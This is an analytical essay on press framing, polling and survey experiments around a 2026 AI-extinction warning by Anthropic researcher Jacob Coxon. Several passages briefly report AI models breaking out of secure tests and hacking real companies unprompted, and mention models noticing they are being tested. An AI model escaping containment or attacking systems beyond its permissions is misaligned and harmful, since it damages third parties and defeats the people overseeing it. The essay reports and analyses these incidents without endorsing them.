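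The labels for Coxon varied even more. The headline of *Scoop*, an interview by Mills (2026) for Axios, called him a "whistleblower". The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* called him a "doomsayer", a word for someone who habitually predicts disaster, and Ball called him a junior researcher. These labels all appeared within the same few weeks, and each gives readers a cue about how far to trust him before they read anything he wrote.

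"Whistleblower" is a poor description of Coxon. The word usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, though he feared it would. He disclosed his colleagues' opinion and alleged that executives in the industry share it privately but choose milder words for the press. That is still news, especially after Hubinger and Marks confirmed what he said about his colleagues, but of a different kind from a leaked document.

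Accounts also differed in how they described Coxon's time at Anthropic. His own first post referred to three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which is accurate but can suggest a long stay at each. Mills reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Critics focused on this, and Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, mentioned a report that it was only about six weeks. A short stay is a fair reason to doubt how well he knew Anthropic's leaders, but it is less reason to doubt what he knew about training large models, which he had done for three years.

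Ball's main complaint is that most coverage assumed the people who make AI know best what it will do. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". They have a point, since a forecast of extinction depends on many questions outside computer science, such as how hard it is to build a biological weapon, how governments would react and how well people could recover from a first disaster. An AI researcher may have no special knowledge of any of these.

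Researchers inside the companies know some relevant things that outsiders can't easily check. Marks wrote that developers have no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also pointed to recent cases in which models from several developers had broken out of secure tests and hacked real companies without anyone asking them to. He is well placed to make these claims because they are about the present. A careful report would treat them as testimony and Hubinger's 10% as a personal judgement. Stanciuc came close to this by explaining what such a probability is and isn't.

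Few of the reports included anyone who disagreed. The Axios explainer on the episode cites seven people by name: Coxon, Hubinger, Hinton, Amodei, Elon Musk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Sanders. Six of them have worked for AI companies or run one, and none of the seven disputes the risk. It cites no computer scientist who thinks the argument fails, and nobody whom AI has already harmed. Nolan did draw on a broader group by citing a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, many of whom don't work for those companies.

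### From an estimate to a headline

Hubinger's estimate had four parts: the probability (more than 10%), the event (AI kills all humans), the period (the next decade) and the source (his personal view). He also said that the risk from existing models was low and that he was worried about AI that improves itself. Headlines are short, and different editors left out different parts.

| Outlet | Headline, in short | What changed |
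|---|---|---|
| CBS News | More than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans" | The period is missing |
| SFist | 10% chance of AI killing "all humans" within 10 years | "More than" is missing |
| TMTPost | Over 10% chance in the next decade that AI will "exterminate humanity" | Nothing important |
| Auton AI News | 10% chance AI kills us by 2030, warns Jacob Coxon | Wrong person, wrong date, and "more than" is missing |

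The error in the last row comes from the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, which is about 2030, and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years, which run to 2036. The combined claim is far more urgent, and neither of them made it. The summary at the top of the article attributes both statements correctly, but many people read only the headline.

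CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* has a subtler problem, which the Slashdot headline shares. Read literally, the wording gives a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. Hubinger first wrote that AI could kill all humans and then gave his probability. Lichtenberg and Axios both took that number as the odds of extinction itself, which is the natural reading. Combining the number with "could" hedges the claim twice and leaves the reader unsure what has a 10% chance of happening.

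The conditions attached to forecasts also get lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher sees a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 30% chance that it would kill everyone if it arrived. If nothing weaker than superintelligence could do this, the chance of extinction within ten years is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. The 30% is a conditional probability, because it applies only if superintelligence arrives. An editor who printed "30% chance AI kills everyone" would be reporting two and a half times the researcher's actual estimate.

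Axios quoted Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board that week, as expecting people to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. If that happened, he said, "most people could die". He did not say how likely either condition was. A headline announcing that an OpenAI board member thinks most people could die would quote him accurately but misrepresent him by leaving out those conditions.

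The opposite mistake is also possible. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summarised Hubinger's estimate for SFist as the risk "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post, as CBS, Nolan and Stanciuc reported it, contains no such condition. Adding it makes his estimate sound like a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. Because the 10% already allows for the chance that somebody acts in time, the summary makes him sound more hopeful than he was.

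His remark about existing models also mattered, because without it a reader could think he was describing the chatbot on their phone. The BBC and Maxwell's summary both kept it. The Chinese technology site TMTPost included it in a brief of a few sentences, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, along with his point about AI that improves itself. The much longer Axios explainer left the remark out.

Nolan's comparison with the 2022 survey shows that even a careful report can blur the differences between these estimates. When asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance, which Nolan describes as close to Hubinger's figure. The percentages are close, but the survey question set no deadline and covered outcomes in which people survive, so Hubinger was considerably more pessimistic than that respondent.

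### The Terminator and other films

Journalists have compared the extinction claim to films since at least 2014, when AFP likened Stephen Hawking's warning to the Terminator movies. These comparisons quickly explain an unfamiliar idea, and almost everyone recognises them. They also add things the researchers' argument does not require, such as metal soldiers, a machine that wakes up and hates people, and a war that humans can win. Readers may dismiss the argument because these details are silly.

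A reader's comment on Slashdot's post about Hubinger shows how the association works. The commenter contrasts "the imaginary risks of skynet", the villainous AI in the Terminator films, with the real effects of data centres' power use, water use and air pollution. Hubinger had not mentioned Skynet or anything like it. The BBC noted that he had not explained how AI might wipe people out, and the commenter took an explanation from the films.

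In September 2026 some journalists instead used the films to make the warning more believable. In *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, an analysis for the Hollywood trade site TheWrap, Cheng (2026) writes that "Terminator 2" had "called it back in 1991" and that warnings from people who work on AI had now "dragged this threat into reality". On 20 September NPR's *All Things Considered* broadcast *Cineplexity* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), a segment on killer AI in the movies whose full title continues "The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming".

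The phrase "saw it coming" treats a screenplay as a prediction that events have begun to confirm. AI models had broken out of tests and attacked other companies' computers, and researchers had said they were afraid, but nothing that happened that September resembled the plot of a Terminator film. The phrase also ignores the possibility that stories influence how people respond to events. Ball argues that AI companies have exploited a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines, so that audiences were ready to believe the warning before they heard any evidence. On that view, reporters should also examine a film that makes the danger "feel more real", in the words of NPR's summary.

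The pictures in the written coverage had less to do with cinema. Fortune used a photograph of Amodei for two articles and the Anthropic logo for a third, and Stanciuc's report also showed the logo. Comic Sands and Prospect used stills of Coxon on television. Axios commissioned a drawing of a giant computer cursor piercing the Earth. These few examples suggest that when a story centres on a named insider, editors can show a real person or company and have less need for a picture of a robot with red eyes.

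### Four reports of the same warning

Headlines and pictures are only part of a frame. The reports also differed in what they presented as the problem, as these four show.

| Report | Angle of the headline | Main material | The problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan, Fortune | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | Posts by three Anthropic researchers, and a survey | Companies race ahead despite their own fears |
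| Mills, Axios | A whistleblower "gave up his equity" | An interview with Coxon | Competition puts pressure on companies to cut corners |
| Cheng, TheWrap | Extinction is "the Wrong Question" | Coxon's post, as the latest of several warnings | Nobody oversees the companies that build the models |
| Rivers and colleagues, NPR | "Hollywood saw it coming" | The history of killer AI in films | Old fictional fears now feel real |

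Nolan and Mills both describe a race, but they give readers different reasons to care about it. Nolan stresses that people still at Anthropic agreed with Coxon, who had left, so the story is about a company and its competitors. Mills focuses on his sincerity by stressing what he gave up. Readers of Mills's report may come away convinced that Coxon meant what he wrote without learning much about whether he was right.

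Cheng calls it "laudable" to raise the threat of extinction but thinks this misses the point. In his view, people discuss rules for the banks, hospitals and film studios that use AI far more than they discuss oversight of the companies that build it. He would rather ask why it is taking so long for anyone to act.

Cheng's approach has the advantage of letting people agree on oversight without agreeing on p(doom). Somebody who worries about fraud and somebody who worries about extinction might both want inspectors inside AI companies. But the two questions are harder to separate than his headline implies, because the kind of oversight needed depends on the danger. A regulator that expects fraud would look at how customers use a finished product, while one that expects AI to escape human control would want to inspect models before release, and perhaps stop some from being trained at all. Coxon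 demanded the second kind of oversight in posts suggesting a temporary ban.

Another Fortune article, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026), also discussed remedies. According to its headline, Coxon "fails to answer the most essential question", namely what people are supposed to do. He had suggested coordination between companies and a possible ban, but these are up to executives and governments, and the ordinary readers whom the headline addresses can do neither.

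### Fear marketing, or science fiction?

Critics of the press say of stories like these either that reporters amplify a scare that companies use to sell their products, or that reporters treat a serious warning from experts as science fiction.

The first complaint assumes that a product powerful enough to end the world must also be worth a fortune. Serazio argues that extinction warnings can therefore double as a sales pitch, and Tenbarge wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Bode lists the most benefits to the industry. He argues that talk of doom exaggerates what the software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect existing companies, helps executives distance themselves from their own bad decisions, and draws attention away from other harms (the distraction hypothesis).

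Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." He told Mills that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. This is good evidence about his motives, though incomplete. He still held shares in OpenAI, and their value could also rise if investors came to believe that AI was about to become immensely powerful. But he had just accused OpenAI, in a post with more than 100 million views, of behaving irresponsibly.

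Hubinger's case is different because he still worked at Anthropic. His post would have been an odd way to promote the company. A company that wants to sell shares may want investors to think its technology is powerful, but it has little reason to tell them that the technology could kill them and that it has no plan to prevent this. Lichtenberg also lists several people and groups who had given similar warnings since 2023, well before the share sale, including Hinton, who left Google to speak freely.

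None of this fully answers Serazio, whose version of the argument does not depend on anyone lying. A sincere warning can still raise a company's value, and executives may tolerate or encourage it for that reason. Amodei's reply to Coxon can be read this way. He agreed about the danger but presented his own company's pace as the responsible answer to it, which paddo describes as a way of keeping hold of the wheel. The motives of Coxon and Hubinger cannot show whether warnings help to sell AI. To test that, someone would have to measure how investors or customers react to the warnings, separately from how they react to the products.

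Bode weakens his case by misdescribing the warning. He writes that the press told people that software had gained "human-level awareness", and he attributes to Coxon the belief that it has "gone sentient". In the posts that news reports quoted, Coxon predicts "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and gain power and resources. That prediction is about what AI will be able to do, not whether it is conscious. Bode also writes that Coxon and others gave no evidence, but Marks did point to the recent hacking incidents. Those incidents show that models sometimes take harmful actions nobody requested, though they are far from showing that AI will kill everyone.

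The complaint is easier to support where it concerns reporters. Bode criticises the New York Times for presenting the resignation to its listeners as a "rebellion" that would "change everything". Two weeks later, he saw no new law and no company slowing down. Ball found that reporters rarely questioned where the estimates came from. Several did raise the commercial motive, including Nolan, who described both companies' plans to sell shares, but few examined how Hubinger arrived at his estimate.

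Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the independent researcher, argues in her newsletter, AI Panic, that journalists give too much space to worst-case claims from a network of AI safety organisations, many of which share the same few wealthy donors. She mainly suspects activists who want to restrain the AI companies, whereas Bode suspects the companies themselves. At most one of these can be the main explanation for a given story, but a reporter who repeats warnings without checking them would be useful to either group.

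An allegation about Coxon fits her account better than Bode's. The technology publication Pirate Wires reported on 24 September that DEY., a public relations firm that represents several prominent advocates of AI safety, had been booking his interviews, even though he had denied working with any outside organisation. According to a summary reposted on the forum Free Republic (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*), the report relied on unnamed sources. If the allegation is true, readers should have known about it, and his denial would count against him. It would not explain why Hubinger and Marks agreed with him, or show that his warning was insincere, since people with a sincere message also hire publicists.

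The best evidence for the second complaint, that the press treats the warning as science fiction, is the vocabulary. "Doomsayer", "Alarming Rant" and Lichtenberg's "AI doomer moment" all describe a temperament and give readers a reason to discount what follows. The news site Mediaite, whose headline Hopkins lists among his sources, reported that an "apocalyptic warning" had sent "chills across the Internet", wording that would suit a favorable review of a horror film. Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly", and that some things once known only from science fiction, such as a model noticing that researchers are testing it, had become "just a daily fact" of the work.

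The articles themselves were more serious than these headlines. The BBC wrote that the debate was shifting from whether AI poses such a risk to how big the risk is. That is nearly the opposite of ridicule, though sceptics could fairly object that it left them out. Stanciuc carefully distinguished Coxon's argument from the cruder summaries in circulation. Reporters can also reasonably be sceptical of an employee of four months who makes an enormous claim. The complaint about science fiction would have been stronger in 2014, when a remark by Hawking could appear beside the Terminator and there was no working system to discuss.

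### Why this warning spread when others had not

Others in the AI industry had raised similar concerns before Coxon. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in a post that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million views. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg, who collected these cases for Fortune, counts Coxon's as at least the fifth such departure or mass statement since 2023.

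Paddo attributes the attention to the replies. Insiders had stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time Hubinger agreed and gave a number. The July letter is a problem for this explanation, because Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, yet it got much less attention. However, its signatories called for a policy, which makes a less striking headline than human extinction. Perhaps a warning needs both support from insiders and a blunt claim to get this much attention.

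Other conditions had changed too. AI models had attacked real companies that summer, Anthropic was weeks away from an enormous share sale, and Coxon had arranged for a national newspaper to publish at almost the same time as the posts. Ball suspects that the posts were a last straw for people already uneasy about the pace of AI. Because these conditions coincided, we can't tell from one episode which mattered most, or whether the story would have spread if one had been missing. Comparing many other warnings, including those that nobody noticed, would give better evidence.

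The episode also doesn't show what news about AI is usually like, because those weeks were unusual. They do show that an extinction claim can move from a social network to national television and the US Senate in about two days. Fortune's explanation, in its summary of *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026), was that "people are finally scared enough to believe it". A view count cannot confirm that claim about what the audience thinks, because X counts people who were frightened, people who laughed and people who never read past the first line in the same way.

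## Experiments and polls on what the coverage does to audiences

In a survey experiment on warnings about AI extinction risk, researchers choose at random who reads a warning, so a later difference between readers and non-readers probably comes from the warning. Pollsters can estimate how many Americans think AI might destroy humanity, but they are much less able to explain why, because they don't control what people have read. The largest experiments so far tested the distraction hypothesis, which is that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms.

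### What critics mean by distraction

The journal Nature made the complaint in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a month after the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic essay responding to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A committee of Britain's House of Lords took a milder view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but it would not rule out a catastrophe.

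Some critics suspect that the distraction is deliberate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of extinction as a diversion tactic by people who also invest heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The worry about distraction predates ChatGPT. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

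The Lords were concerned with how policymakers spend their time, and Gebru with the motives of investors. Neither claim is easy to test in a survey. But researchers can directly test an assumption the complaint often includes, that ordinary people will care less about a biased hiring program just after reading about the end of the world.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments that tested for such distraction in 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one experiment.

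In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with the opening lines of a story. A second group read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

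Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

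The table shows how far the catastrophe headlines moved the average rating, compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
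| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, about three would still pass that test by chance, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards to account for the number of tests.

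The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was modest, a rise of 0.28, equivalent to roughly one reader in four moving up one point on the five-point scale. Ratings of present harms mostly rose too, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, though only the first of those increases remained significant after the adjustment. Perhaps any alarming story about AI makes people a little more suspicious of AI in general.

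The exception came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. One plausible explanation is that a biased hiring program seems less serious when compared with human extinction. But the effect did not reappear in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence on impact mixed and conclude that they found no consistent sign of distraction. That is a fair summary, though it is weaker than the claim in their title.

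Their other main finding is that people worry more about present harms than about extinction. In June, participants rated present harms well above existential risks for capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings don't quite measure worry, though. Biased software already exists, so even someone very worried about extinction should rate bias as more likely. Participants rated present harms and existential risks about equally on impact, although one would expect extinction to score far higher. Either they didn't take the catastrophe literally or they gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad.

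### What a single reading leaves untested

A person filling in rating scales can be very concerned about every risk, but distraction arises when somebody has to choose among them. A newspaper has limited space on its front page, and a legislator who spends the morning at a briefing on superintelligence can't spend it at a hearing on facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two experiments to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the main text of their article gives no figures for the rankings.

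*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, is roughly right to count the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and to treat the effects on funding, regulators' attention and institutional agendas as open questions. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing this would mean checking whether newspapers run fewer stories about present harms in weeks full of extinction stories, or whether committees that take up extinction drop other work on AI.

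The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, publicly admitted he had been wrong when the experiments came out, and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also doubts the version of the argument about policy. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. This is one informed observer's impression, and no randomized experiment has tested how hearing about extinction affects legislatures.

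The experiments also measured opinions soon after a single reading. The effect could fade by the next day, or build up in people who see such headlines every week. Five short texts from an invented newspaper page are weaker exposure than the coverage of September 2026, when viewers could watch a named employee of an AI company repeat the warning on several channels.

### An hour at Harvard

Nate Soares, who co-wrote "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", spoke in a lecture hall at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for about 13 minutes on why he thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*,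 so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

Respondents twice estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the companies does much to stop them. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people in the middle changing their answers can move the median by 20 percentage points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and six went down.

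About 180 people attended. These figures come from the 89 who completed both surveys, while another 40 answered only the first. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, these figures would overstate how persuaded the audience was.

The event had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. People might also raise their estimates after thinking about catastrophe on their own for an hour, or because they felt they should out of politeness to the author. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. Organisers could add a control group by inviting twice as many people as the hall holds, choosing half at random to attend, and surveying everyone.

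The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book that predicts the end of humanity, and its median estimate at the start was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question without the assumption about outside interference. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Agreement had little room to rise, and it reached only 96%. It's hard to guess from this how someone who starts with an estimate of 2% and has little interest in the subject would react to the same talk.

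Nine of the 15 people who reported knowing a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits the idea that the arguments most affect people who haven't heard them before. However, the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so someone shaken by the talk may have decided that they had known very little.

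### Five minutes of reading

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a similar experiment with 111 people who had graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a short text and rated the statements again.

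Field assigned the texts at random. One was an excerpt from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on why alignment is hard. Another was from an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, and a third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a dramatic account of AI progress in the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI and served as the baseline.

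Readers' concern about catastrophe rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. They reacted to the frightening texts much as they did to the WIRED article. Some were openly irritated, and one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field suggests that experts hold firm worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and that a short text won't shift them, but the sample is too small to establish that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a study of that size would miss an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found with thousands of people. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

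The two studies don't really contradict each other. The Harvard audience heard a committed speaker argue for an hour and gave probabilities, while Field's experts read for less than five minutes and rated general statements. The few self-described experts at Harvard also hardly changed their estimates. Field's study has one advantage over the Harvard study because it included a baseline text. If concern had risen after all four readings, it would have been clear that the arguments for extinction were not the reason.

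### What campaigners have tried

Campaigners also run tests to find out which messages change public opinion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. They work for a campaign agency and for groups that want stricter governance of AI, and they argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. They suggest this is partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect an abstract catastrophe to their own lives. They recommend talking about nearer harms and single out jobs and children as promising themes.

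Critics who hold the distraction hypothesis fear that extinction will draw attention away from everything else. These campaigners find nearly the reverse, that extinction is too remote to hold anybody's attention. Both could be right about different audiences, since a subject can fascinate legislators without interesting most voters.

In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages on AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the sequence that worked in all the groups began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophes. This sequence is a compromise in which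 present harms prepare listeners for the larger warning instead of competing with it. But Engagious did not randomly assign people to different sequences, and focus groups are too small to represent the public.

People's reactions may also depend on whether they hear the other side. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four rounds of a survey that showed Americans arguments for AI risk. Without counterarguments, the arguments raised people's estimates of the danger slightly more often than they lowered them. With counterarguments, the effect reversed. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and found the results "very confusing", so the reversal is only a hint. If it holds, a news report that quotes a sceptic could have the opposite effect from one that leaves sceptics out, as many reports did in September 2026.

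### How the wording changes the answer

The polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives figures from late 2024 for this wording, and YouGov reported an increase in 2025. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI.

Other pollsters phrased the question differently. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll by the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

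| When | Who answered | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 (MarketingProfs) | 1,110 adults | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 36% concerned |
| Later in 2025 (YouGov) | adults | The same | 43% concerned |
| October 2025 (SmarterArticles) | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| March 2026 (YouGov) | adults | Concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race? | 41% concerned |
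| May–June 2026 (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | adults | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |

Most of the nearly threefold difference between the last two rows probably comes from the wording of the questions rather than from a rise in fear of extinction over the summer. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely. Quinnipiac asked whether people were at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and a person who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably answer yes. In 2023, 76% of voters already agreed when a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked in similarly mild terms whether AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race.

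"Concerned" is also ambiguous here. Some respondents will take the question to be how bad the end of humanity would be, and others how much they actually worry about it, given how unlikely they think it is. Questions about likelihood avoid this problem, but their results can differ widely, as with the 53% in October 2025 and the 27% the following summer. "Destroy humanity" is a looser phrase than "go extinct", and one poll covered all adults while the other covered registered voters, but neither difference obviously explains a gap of 26 points.

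Headlines can also overstate poll results. On 16 September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The same day, Common Dreams covered what appears to be the same poll under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore (2026) reported on a Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People who see a moderate risk are not necessarily afraid, let alone terrified, and the "now" in Landymore's title implies a change that one poll cannot measure.

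### Prompted and unprompted worries

All these questions are what pollsters call prompted questions, because they mention extinction and ask people to react. An open question leaves respondents to bring up the subject themselves, and it gives a better idea of what is on their minds.

The Argument's poll shows how large the gap can be. Only 6% of voters chose AI as one of their two most important issues. According to Jain, 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the 27% who thought extinction was likely. If respondents chose from a list, the question about top issues wasn't fully open, but it still made voters weigh AI against the cost of living and healthcare.

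One interpretation, given in the headline of Jain's piece, is that these voters "don't care". They may instead have given an easy answer, "somewhat likely", to a question they had never thought about. Or they may believe their answer but see no point in voting on the risk, because they don't expect any politician to prevent it. SmarterArticles describes a similar mismatch in the Yahoo survey, in which 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

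Results differ again when people are asked to compare risks. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three things that were "the most likely to cause human extinction", and 55% chose nuclear war and 34% climate change. Someone who would have called AI a concern if asked about it alone could easily have chosen three older fears instead. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may therefore have had terrorists or governments in mind.

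The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published on 8 October, reports that 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast, rather than too slow or at about the right pace. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

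News reports mention that second figure alongside the danger of AI escaping its makers, but the published results include no question about extinction. People can want human control because they fear a superintelligence or because they want a doctor to check an automated diagnosis. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch says he worries most about job losses, including his own. He also mentions "Terminator" and says, "People relate to that". A pollster could have recorded him as worried about jobs, extinction or both, depending on the question.

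### Why a trend can't isolate the effect of news

Concern about extinction has probably grown. It rose from 36% to 43% on YouGov's question, and two polls of about 1,100 people can differ by only roughly four points by chance. But Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots and that few pollsters have repeated the same question over many years.

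Two Quinnipiac polls are the closest thing to a comparison of opinion before and after September 2026. In March and again in September, they asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, "little changed" from March, despite a huge number of extinction stories in between. But the question was about daily life, and someone could become much more worried about superintelligence without changing their mind about chatbots and spam.

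Even a clear jump in concern would have several possible causes. AI models attacked real companies during the summer of 2026, and people might have become alarmed about the attacks rather than about Coxon's posts. Many people had also spent another year using AI at work or watching employers replace staff with it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that general concern was already rising in June, before the attacks and the resignation. Public fear can also increase coverage, because editors publish more stories about what their readers already fear.

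Politics is another possible cause. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If extinction stories had frightened everyone who saw them, concern should have risen in both groups. There is also no sign that liberals read more of these stories, since right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks slightly more often than left-leaning ones in the counts up to October 2024. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have mattered more, by making views on AI a matter of party. Liberals and conservatives might also have seen the same warnings but trusted different people to interpret them.

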